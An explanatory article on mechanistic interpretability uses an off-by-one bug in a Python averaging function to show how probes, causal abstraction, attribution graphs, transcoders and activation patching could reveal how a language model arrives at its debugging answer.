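# Explaining a language model's debugging answer from its internal mechanisms

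## What a debugging answer requires and what would count as explaining it

Debugging means finding and fixing errors in a program's code. Programmers now hand much of this work to large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. A programmer pastes in a faulty function and describes the problem, and the model replies with a diagnosis and a corrected version. Anyone can check the corrected version by running it, but finding out how the model arrived at it is much harder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, work on this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it.

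Consider a short Python function meant to return the average of a list of numbers:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        total += xs[i]
    return total / len(xs)
```

A user reports that `mean([2, 4, 6])` returns 3.33 instead of 4. The function loops over `range(1, len(xs))`, but Python counts list positions from 0, so the loop never adds the first element. The model replies that the loop skips the first element and suggests using `range(len(xs))` instead.

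### Three routes to the same reply

A programmer might reach this diagnosis by simulation, which here means running the loop by hand. The loop adds 4 and 6 to get 10, and 10/3 is 3.33, which matches the report. The full list sums to 12, and the loop never added the first element.

A model could write the same sentence by pattern matching, without adding any numbers. Loops that start one place too late are a common bug, and the text that models learn from contains many examples, often followed by the correction. The code `range(1, len(xs))` in a function called `mean` may be enough to make the model write "skips the first element", whatever numbers the user supplies.

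A model can also work back from the symptom and hardly use the loop. The report gives 3.33 for a list of three numbers, so the function's total must have been 10. The list sums to 12, and the missing 2 is the first element. This reasoning needs the list, the two figures in the report and the line that divides by the length, but it would work even if the loop's header were blank.

There is some reason to take each of these seriously. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested models on generating test cases and on classifying execution paths to detect bugs. It concluded that their reasoning can replace "to a certain extent" symbolic execution, a technique that works out which inputs send a program down which branch. This suggests that models may simulate the code, but *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that earlier studies of this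 ability mostly scored the final output without examining the reasoning. In support of pattern matching, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that models working on bug-prone code reproduced 44% of historical bugs from their training data word for word. That finding concerns writing code, though, and may not apply to reading it. The evidence for working back is more indirect. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) found that models often follow a misleading comment or function name over the code itself. A bug report is also text about code, so it might influence them in a similar way, but the study did not test bug reports.

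Well-chosen inputs distinguish the three routes. In `mean([0, 4, 8])` the skipped element is 0, so the loop still sums to 12 and the function returns the correct answer, 4. Simulation finds no failure and working back finds no gap to explain, but pattern matching still flags the loop. In a second test, the user misreports the result of `mean([2, 4, 6])` as 2. That implies a sum of 6, which is 6 short of the correct 12 and points to the last element. A third test fixes the function in an unusual way, by setting `total = xs[0]` before the loop, but keeps the user's complaint that it returns 3.33.

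| Code and report | Simulation | Pattern matching | Working back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, 3.33 on [2, 4, 6] | Skips the first element | Skips the first element | Skips the first element |
| Original code, 4 on [0, 4, 8] | No failure on this input | Skips the first element | Nothing missing |
| Original code, 2 on [2, 4, 6] | Code gives 3.33, so the report is off | Skips the first element | Skips the last element |
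| `total = xs[0]`, 3.33 on [2, 4, 6] | Code gives 4, so the report is off | Skips the first element | Skips the first element |

Tests like these narrow the possibilities but can't settle which route a model uses, because each route could be extended to fit the results. A model that simulates the code might try a few lists of its own as well as the user's, and so object to the loop even when the user mentions only [0, 4, 8]. A model that matches patterns might use a richer pattern that includes the line `total = xs[0]`, and so accept the repaired function. A model can also use more than one route. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found evidence that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and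 then from Texas to Austin, while also using a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If a model debugs in a similar way, more than one algorithm contributes to its answer, and only examining its internals could show how much each contributes.

### What there is to look at inside

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. For each token position, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in the models that Abdelsalam and colleagues examined), and each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back.

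Layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, while MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. In the `mean` example, the model writes its diagnosis many positions after the digit 1 in `range(1, len(xs))`. If the digit plays any part in the diagnosis, attention heads have to carry information about it forward, perhaps in several steps. An MLP along the way might combine "the loop starts at 1" with "lists start at 0" to produce "one element is left out".

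After its last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token it could write next, and a higher score means a higher probability. It writes one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The reply is therefore a long series of choices, most of which don't matter to a programmer, but a few determine the diagnosis. For example, if the loop skips the first item, "first" has to score higher than "last" after the words "the loop skips the".

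Researchers usually can't read a model's computation from individual neurons, the single units inside an MLP, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. They therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that they take to represent one concept each, such as "Texas" or possibly "off-by-one loop". A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Attribution graphs, the tool behind the Dallas result, map how features influence one another in producing a single output token.

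### Present, influential, or part of the algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we can already account for everything a network does in terms of its vectors and weights, but that such an account gives a human reader no understanding. They want a description at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, meaning the steps between input and output in terms a person can follow. They also warn against "just-so" stories, which have no connection to the model's actual workings. The claim that the model simulated the loop in `mean` is such a story until somebody checks it against the model's internal states.

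The weakest result such a check can give is that information is present. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and the probe reliably reads the loop's total, 10, from the residual stream near the end of the function. This seems to suggest that the model is simulating the code, but it doesn't show that the model uses the total. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network for which that assumption is false. The network takes three numbers i, j and k and returns their sum. Its first hidden unit holds i + j, its second holds i + j + k and its third holds k, and the output multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j perfectly from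 the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

Trained networks also show this split between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid and compared probes with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did badly, but moving the activation of a single shape from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. The model was small, the pictures were artificial, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the same happens with code. It still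 shows that we can't infer whether a model uses information from whether a probe can read it.

Amnesic probing deletes the information that a probe has found and then measures what the model does without it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts how this method showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters for the task. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four mechanistic methods for correcting models' own mistakes in a safety-critical task. The methods could not correct the mistakes, even though the models represented the relevant information almost perfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly concludes that probes are for generating hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

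If changing a component changes the output, the component has a causal influence on it, but this doesn't show what algorithm the model uses. For example, disabling an MLP that the model needs for writing grammatical English will also impair its diagnosis of `mean`. Numerical scores of influence have a related weakness, which Geiger and colleagues showed in 2021 with another small network. The network adds four numbers, say 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit computes 3 + 4 = 7, another computes 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients, a standard method for scoring contributions, correctly gives each unit a 7, but the scores don't show that the units add different halves of the input. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite similar guidance on activation patching, which says that a result shows an activation contributed under one particular set-up and is not a complete explanation of the model's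 algorithm.

### Causal abstraction

The claim that a model runs a stated algorithm needs a stricter test, such as causal abstraction. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others, and matches each variable to an internal state of the network that supposedly holds its value. The claim passes only if changing an internal state changes the network's answer in the same way that changing the matching variable changes the algorithm's answer.

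Geiger and colleagues explain this in the 2021 paper with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the partial sum, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. Replacing its partial sum with the one from another input, (4, 5, 6), makes it return 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the matching internal state from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3) must make the network answer 12 as well. This is called an interchange intervention. The network's answer has to match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, and the state that supposedly holds the third number has to pass the same test.

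For `mean`, simulation has at least two intermediate variables, the loop's total and the length of the list. Suppose the user asks only what the function returns. On [2, 4, 6] the total is 10, the length is 3 and the answer is 3.33. On [1, 5, 9, 1] the total is 15, the length is 4 and the answer is 3.75. If we move only the total from the run on the longer list into the run on the shorter one, simulation predicts 15/3 = 5, which is the answer to neither question. If the model did output 5, the state we moved would have to hold something very like a total, which the model then divides by a length held elsewhere.

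The same method can separate the rival routes to the debugging answer. We can insert the state that supposedly holds the total from a run on [0, 4, 8], where it is 12, into the run on [2, 4, 6]. If the model simulates the code, it should now compute an output of 4 and contradict the user's report. If it matches patterns or works back, its reply should stay the same, because neither route uses the loop's total. Working back uses the gap between the correct sum and the reported one. If the model takes that route, replacing the gap of 2 with the gap of 6 from the misreported case should change "first" to "last" in its reply.

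The network and the algorithm rarely match perfectly in practice, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps on which the two give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. Accuracy can fall below 100% even when the network's ordinary outputs are all correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gets a logical function right on all four possible inputs. With two intermediate variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, there are 32 swaps to try. The network disagrees with the algorithm on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25%, so it computes the function at least partly by other means.

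Some swaps on trained language models have come out as predicted. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" features found with a sentence about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The 2021 paper applied the full procedure to BERT, an older language model, on a test of logical inference between sentences. BERT scored 88% and partly implemented the tree-shaped algorithm that the researchers proposed. A model that scored 46% showed no sign of that algorithm.

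Passing the test is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because several algorithms can pass at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to search exhaustively. Both candidate algorithms they tried matched the network's states perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. In a separate search that began with sub-networks, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own, each open to an average of 535.8 interpretations. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer possible explanations, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they are trained on a very wide range of tasks. But larger networks had more, and nobody has shown that the problem goes away at scale.

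The other reason concerns how the researcher finds the match. A variable may be spread across several neurons, so researchers usually search over directions in the activations, which keeps the match linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the match may be any function, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task with models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the accuracy must have come from the matching function. Restricting the search to linear matches avoids this problem but misses any variable that the network stores in some other form.

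For the `mean` reply, a high score for simulation would be weak evidence on its own. It would be much stronger evidence if the match were simple and held on new functions and lists, and if pattern matching and working back failed the same swaps. A mixture of routes is harder to test because no single algorithm will score well on every input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses such cases by combining several algorithms into one account that fits the network more closely than any of them alone.

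### Candidate steps

These tests require dividing a debugging answer into parts small enough to match with internal states. A plausible first division has four parts, which are hypotheses about what the model does. The model's reply reads as though it went through all four, but that isn't evidence that it did.

The model may track which list `xs` refers to, where `i` starts, and what `total` holds after each pass. Simulation requires this tracking, but pattern matching needs almost none of it. The model may also compare the code with the user's report, and possibly with the name `mean`, which indicates what the function should return. Working back relies almost entirely on the report, while simulation uses it mainly as a check.

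The model may represent that something is wrong in an internal state that differs between the faulty function and a correct one. That state could track the failure itself or a suspicious-looking loop. The function happens to return the right number on [0, 4, 8], so a state that tracks failure would be inactive on that input, while one that tracks the loop's appearance would stay active.

Finally, the model writes the diagnosis and the fix, but the fix may not depend on the diagnosis. Correct averaging functions are so common in the training text that a model could produce `range(len(xs))` from memory and write the sentence about the first element separately. If so, intervening to change "first" to "last" in the diagnosis would leave the fix unchanged.

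## How the path to one output token is traced

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. In the `mean` example, the obvious token to choose is "first". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build such a graph and applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model. A graph supplies candidate intermediate states, which a researcher needs before testing any of them against an algorithm.

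### Replacing the MLPs

The method depends on features, and the best-known tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE scores an activation vector x against a large set of directions, sets the low scores to zero and rebuilds x from the few that remain:

```
a = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec
```

The vector a holds the activation of each feature, σ sets low scores to zero, and the b terms are constant offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction one feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping L0 low, where L0 is the average number of features active on a token.

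A transcoder is meant to describe how an MLP turns one vector into another, whereas an SAE lists what a vector contains at one point in the model. The transcoder has the same form as an SAE but takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reports that transcoders trained on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters performed at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

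Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

```
a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))
ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)
```

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The training loss adds the squared prediction errors of all layers to a penalty on active features:

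```
loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ a_i(ℓ))
```

The tanh function levels off, so the penalty mostly discourages a feature from being active at all and hardly grows once the feature is strongly active. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and c sets how quickly it levels off. The largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

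Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graph because their features can write to many layers. Models often repeat the same information across layers, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in layer 1.

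Once the transcoder is trained, we can run the prompt with the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time isn't good enough for explaining a particular answer. Small errors in early layers also feed into later ones and grow.

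They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. They also hold the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier positions) and the normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the original run. Normalisation rescales a vector before it enters a layer.

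The corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original only because the corrections make the outputs match, so it could still reach "first" through steps that the original model never uses.

### Working out an edge

Once attention and normalisation are fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a matter of multiplying and adding. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge weight is

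```
A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t
```

The source has activation a_s and output direction d_s(ℓ) at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's input direction in the residual stream. J(ℓ) is the fixed linear map from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position, covering every route through attention heads and the residual stream. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one before the target's.

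Suppose, in a toy example with invented numbers, that the residual stream holds two numbers per position. A feature for "loop starts at 1" is active at strength 4 on the digit in `range(1, len(xs))`, and its output direction is (1, 0.5). At the last word of "the loop skips the", one attention head gives that digit a weight of 0.6 and swaps the two numbers it copies. Each unit of the feature's activation therefore contributes 0.6 × (0.5, 1) = (0.3, 0.6) at that last word.

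The target is a feature for "start of the list left out", which reads along the direction (1, 2). Its linear response is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5. Multiplying this by the source's activation of 4 gives an edge of 4 × 1.5 = 6.

Other edges reach the same target. Suppose a feature for "list positions start at 0" contributes 2, an error node contributes 1, and a feature for ordinary averaging code contributes −1.5. The target's total input is the sum of all its edges, 7.5. If its threshold is 5, the target activates with a value of 7.5. Without the edge from the digit, the sum would be 1.5 and the target would stay at zero.

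### Pruning, grouping and labelling

The finished graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and candidate output token. Around a hundred features are active at each position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

To find the part worth reading, the pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. It then sums the strength of every path, long or short, from each node to the output. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, that sum is

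```
B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I
```

In the toy case, the absolute values add up to 10.5, so the digit's edge accounts for 6/10.5, or 57%, of the target's input. If the target supplies half the input to "first", this path contributes 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.29.

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. On one prompt asking for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a looser setting left 236. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

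A researcher then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, the tokens it makes more likely and the features connected to it. Early layers tend to contain features for particular input words, and late layers contain features that promote a particular output, such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are harder to label. Even for addition, the researchers found that they had mislabelled several features from text examples alone, which they could discover because they could test each feature on every possible pair of numbers.

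Features are also narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They therefore group features that play the same role on a prompt into a "supernode". For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because all that matters here is that the word begins with D. The researchers group features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered every case. Someone who expects the model to simulate a loop could easily group features so that the model appears to simulate one.

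### A hypothetical graph for "first"

For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% confidence. In the real graph for this prompt, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of several sports. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" and raises the score of basketball while lowering that of football.

The graph for "first" might divide in a similar way, with one path promoting words about position and others determining which of those words the model outputs. The paths below are invented examples of what the model could be doing.

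| Starts from | Passes through | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| "skips the" in the reply | A word for a position comes next | Raises "first", "last" and "second" |
| `range(1, len(xs))` | Familiar loop that starts too late | Raises "first" (pattern matching) |
| The loop body and [2, 4, 6] | Total is 4, then 10; 2 never added | Raises "first" (simulation) |
| 3.33 and [2, 4, 6] in the report | Total must have been 10; 2 is missing | Raises "first" (working back) |

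If several of these paths appeared together, their relative strengths would suggest how much each one contributes. But the graph treats all the text before "first" as fixed input, including the model's own words. If the model had already written "the range begins at index 1", the strongest path to "first" might start at that phrase, and the researcher would need another graph to find out why the model wrote it.

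The graph also depends on which outputs are traced. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released the method as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*. By default it traces the most likely output tokens, stopping when they cover 95% of the probability or when it reaches ten tokens. If the model gives "first" a probability of 97%, "last" won't be in the graph. The library also accepts custom targets, so a researcher could trace the logit margin, which is the model's score for "first" minus its score for "last". Paths that raise both scores equally would then cancel out.

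### Why a head attends to a particular token

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the explanation. The graph shows what moved between positions, but not why the head moved that rather than something else. In the toy edge, the head's weight of 0.6 on the digit came from the original run, and the graph doesn't explain it. With a weight of 0.1, the edge would have been 1 and the target's total input 2.5, below its threshold.

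Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes many graphs "essentially useless". In one of their examples, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model picked that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

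This problem is likely to be severe for code. To interpret `xs[i]`, a model has to use attention heads to find the line that sets `i`. The model could even diagnose the bug by selecting which token to attend to. If a head attends to the 1 in the loop's header because it conflicts with the rule that lists start at 0, the attention pattern has located the bug, but the graph would show only that information about the digit came from the right position.

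Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to deal with this. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by computing a score,

```
score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k
```

where x_q is the residual stream at the current position, x_k is the residual stream at the earlier one, and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. If SAEs break each vector into features, the score breaks into terms for pairs of features, plus terms for constants and errors. A pair with activations a_i and a_j and directions v_i and v_j contributes a_i a_j v_iᵀ W_QK v_j. For `mean`, a large term might pair "looking for the cause" at the current position with "loop starts at 1" at the digit. A hundred features at each position would give 10,000 pairs to sort through.

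They also had to identify which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they put SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and traced one layer at a time. The drawback is that effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

In the Aunt Sally sentence, the relevant heads searched both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what those heads read at "Sally", Haiku predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, and adding that feature to a wrong option shifted the model's choice. The researchers couldn't fully explain how the "correct answer" feature arose, because error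 nodes hid the inputs it received from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues also found heads that check whether two things agree, which is close to what debugging needs. They asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' input at the colour word changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, and the researchers saw no clear sign that the model computed the sum first. A model might similarly detect that a loop and a reported result disagree without ever representing the loop's total. But the evidence covers only a few short prompts, and the researchers call their conclusion preliminary.

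A token's attention weight depends on its own score and the scores at all the other positions. Suppose the digit scores 2 and three other tokens score 0. The digit then gets 71% of the weight. If one of the others rises to 2, the digit's share falls to 44%, even though its own score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for every position, but they have no automatic way to identify the ones that mattered by reducing another position's weight.

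Other researchers are working on the same problem without a full graph. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that attention heads write into some tokens and read from others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which heads compare positions into readable parts and measures how much of each attention score remains unexplained. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, now lets users generate graphs that include attention. Generalising about a head from a few prompts is risky. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, warns in its presentation of HeadVis, a tool for studying heads, that a head can behave quite differently on a specific dataset than on text in general.

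### Attention patterns in a code model

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) catalogued attention patterns rather than explaining single answers. They covered every head in StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, as the models filled gaps in ordinary Java files.

The researchers treated each head's attention over 256 tokens as a picture. They trained a vision model on 72 million of these pictures to fill in the hidden half of each, and used it to produce a compact description of each picture. They then clustered each head's descriptions across eleven tasks, including completing variable names, numbers, operators, closing brackets and line endings. When they fed in random tokens for one task, some square-shaped patterns seen with real code did not appear.

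The patterns carry some information about whether the model is right. A classifier given only the cluster each head fell into predicted whether a completion was correct with 55% to 70% accuracy. Guessing would score 50%, because half the samples were correct. Accuracy was highest for line endings, at just over 70% for the largest model. It was between 55% and 60% for strings and variable names, although getting a variable name right usually matters much more to a programmer than where a line ends.

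Katzy and colleagues then switched off the heads that the classifier relied on most. They tested this on 2,000 examples, half of which the model had originally got right. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct answers, for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, which is the 13.6% improvement they report. For strings, the largest gain was 112, in the smallest model. Switching off too many heads made the model get every previously correct answer wrong.

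They suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits, but they haven't tested this. They present the method as a way to find heads worth closer study that takes little compute. It could narrow the search for relevant heads in a model explaining `mean`, though filling a gap in Java code is a different task from diagnosing a bug.

### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is only a rough guide because they judged what was satisfying themselves, but they had good reason to make the method work. Ameisen and colleagues describe the circuits as partial even in the successful cases.

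Some of the loss comes from the transcoder. In March 2025 the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. Haiku, the more capable model, was harder to reproduce, with an error of 21.7% and 235 features active per token.

These errors can hide the interesting part of an answer. On one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input through cross-layer features, compared with 37% through per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error nodes. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Unusual code might cause the same problem, although Ameisen and colleagues didn't test that. Their published sample of development prompts includes two Python fragments, both for the model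 to complete.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the inactivity is what matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, so an ordinary graph doesn't show the suppression. A model might likewise have a "this code is fine" feature, active by default, that the bug in `mean` turns off. To find it, a researcher would have to run the model on both the faulty function and a corrected one and look for features active on only one of them. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts in this way.

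The transcoder may not work the way the model does. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. That correlation is high enough to generate hypotheses, but not to trust an individual edge. In a broader test, the researchers disturbed the model and its stand-in at the same point and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. After several layers, they were much less similar. A path from `range(1, len(xs))` to "first" through many layers is therefore less reliable than a short one near the output.

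The features themselves may be wrong, which is a more basic problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that an SAE learns incorrect features if its L0 is badly chosen. They generated artificial activations from known features, so they could check what the SAE recovered. One experiment used five features, with an average of two active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered them perfectly, but one with an L0 of 1.8 mixed features that tended to occur together, even though it started from the correct answer.

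Training encourages this blending of features. In a larger experiment, the correct L0 was 11, and the researchers set it to 5. The SAE with blended features had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than one with exactly the right features (4.88), so choosing by reconstruction error would have selected the wrong SAE.

The SAEs for two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, did best on a separate benchmark at an L0 of around 200, but many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs, not transcoders, but transcoders also trade accuracy against sparsity. Loops and off-by-one errors often occur together in code, so a dictionary with a badly chosen L0 could produce a feature that looks like "off-by-one loop" but responds partly to any loop. Their results are also partly reassuring, because SAEs that used JumpReLU and Anthropic's training procedure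 tended to settle near the correct L0 on the artificial data over a wide range of penalties.

### Models that others can trace

Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers need open models with trained transcoders. According to Anthropic, two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the tracing library, whose first graphs for Google's Gemma models used transcoders from Google's GemmaScope project. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor in December 2025, and *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes. They also cover the instruction-tuned versions, which matter here because they are trained to answer users' questions.

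| Model | Parameters | Transcoders available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer; cross-layer for 270M and 1B only |

The table combines the models listed for *circuit-tracer* with the coverage given on the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*. None of these models is specialised for code. Cross-layer transcoders are probably scarce partly because training them takes so much compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on an H100, a high-end AI chip, takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million. For most of the larger models, a researcher tracing the word "first" therefore has to use per-layer transcoders and follow longer paths. On one analogy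 prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

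## How a proposed mechanism is tested by intervention

A path in an attribution graph, such as one from the digit in `range(1, len(xs))` to the word "first", is a guess about how the model works. To test it, a researcher changes an internal state on that path while the model runs and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. The researcher can copy in a state from another run (activation patching), remove a component's contribution (ablation), or add a chosen direction to the activations (steering).

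### Removing a state or replacing it

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero. But the component may never otherwise output zero, so later layers may fail merely because the input is unfamiliar. The paper on *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns about zero ablation for this reason. Researchers often substitute the component's average output over many prompts instead. If the answer then disappears, it depended on something specific to the component's output on this prompt.

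Ablation can show that a component contributes to an answer, but not what information it contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component might disrupt what it represents about the landmark, the language and the kind of question all at once. Replacing the component's activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

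Activation patching copies an activation from a source run into a destination run, and the direction determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the model finds a bug when it reads the faulty `mean` with a report of 3.33, and finds none when it reads a corrected `mean` with a report of 4. Copying a state from the faulty run into the corrected run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the diagnosis. Copying the matching state in the other direction tests whether the diagnosis needs the state it replaces.

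Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why these tests can give opposite results. Suppose a model can use two clues to diagnose a bug, a suspicious loop header and a reported result that is too low. It might need both clues, as in an AND gate, or either one might be enough, as in an OR gate.

| How the model uses the clues | Copy one clue into the corrected run | Replace one clue in the faulty run |
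|---|---|---|
| Needs both | No diagnosis | Diagnosis disappears |
| Either is enough | Diagnosis appears | Diagnosis remains |

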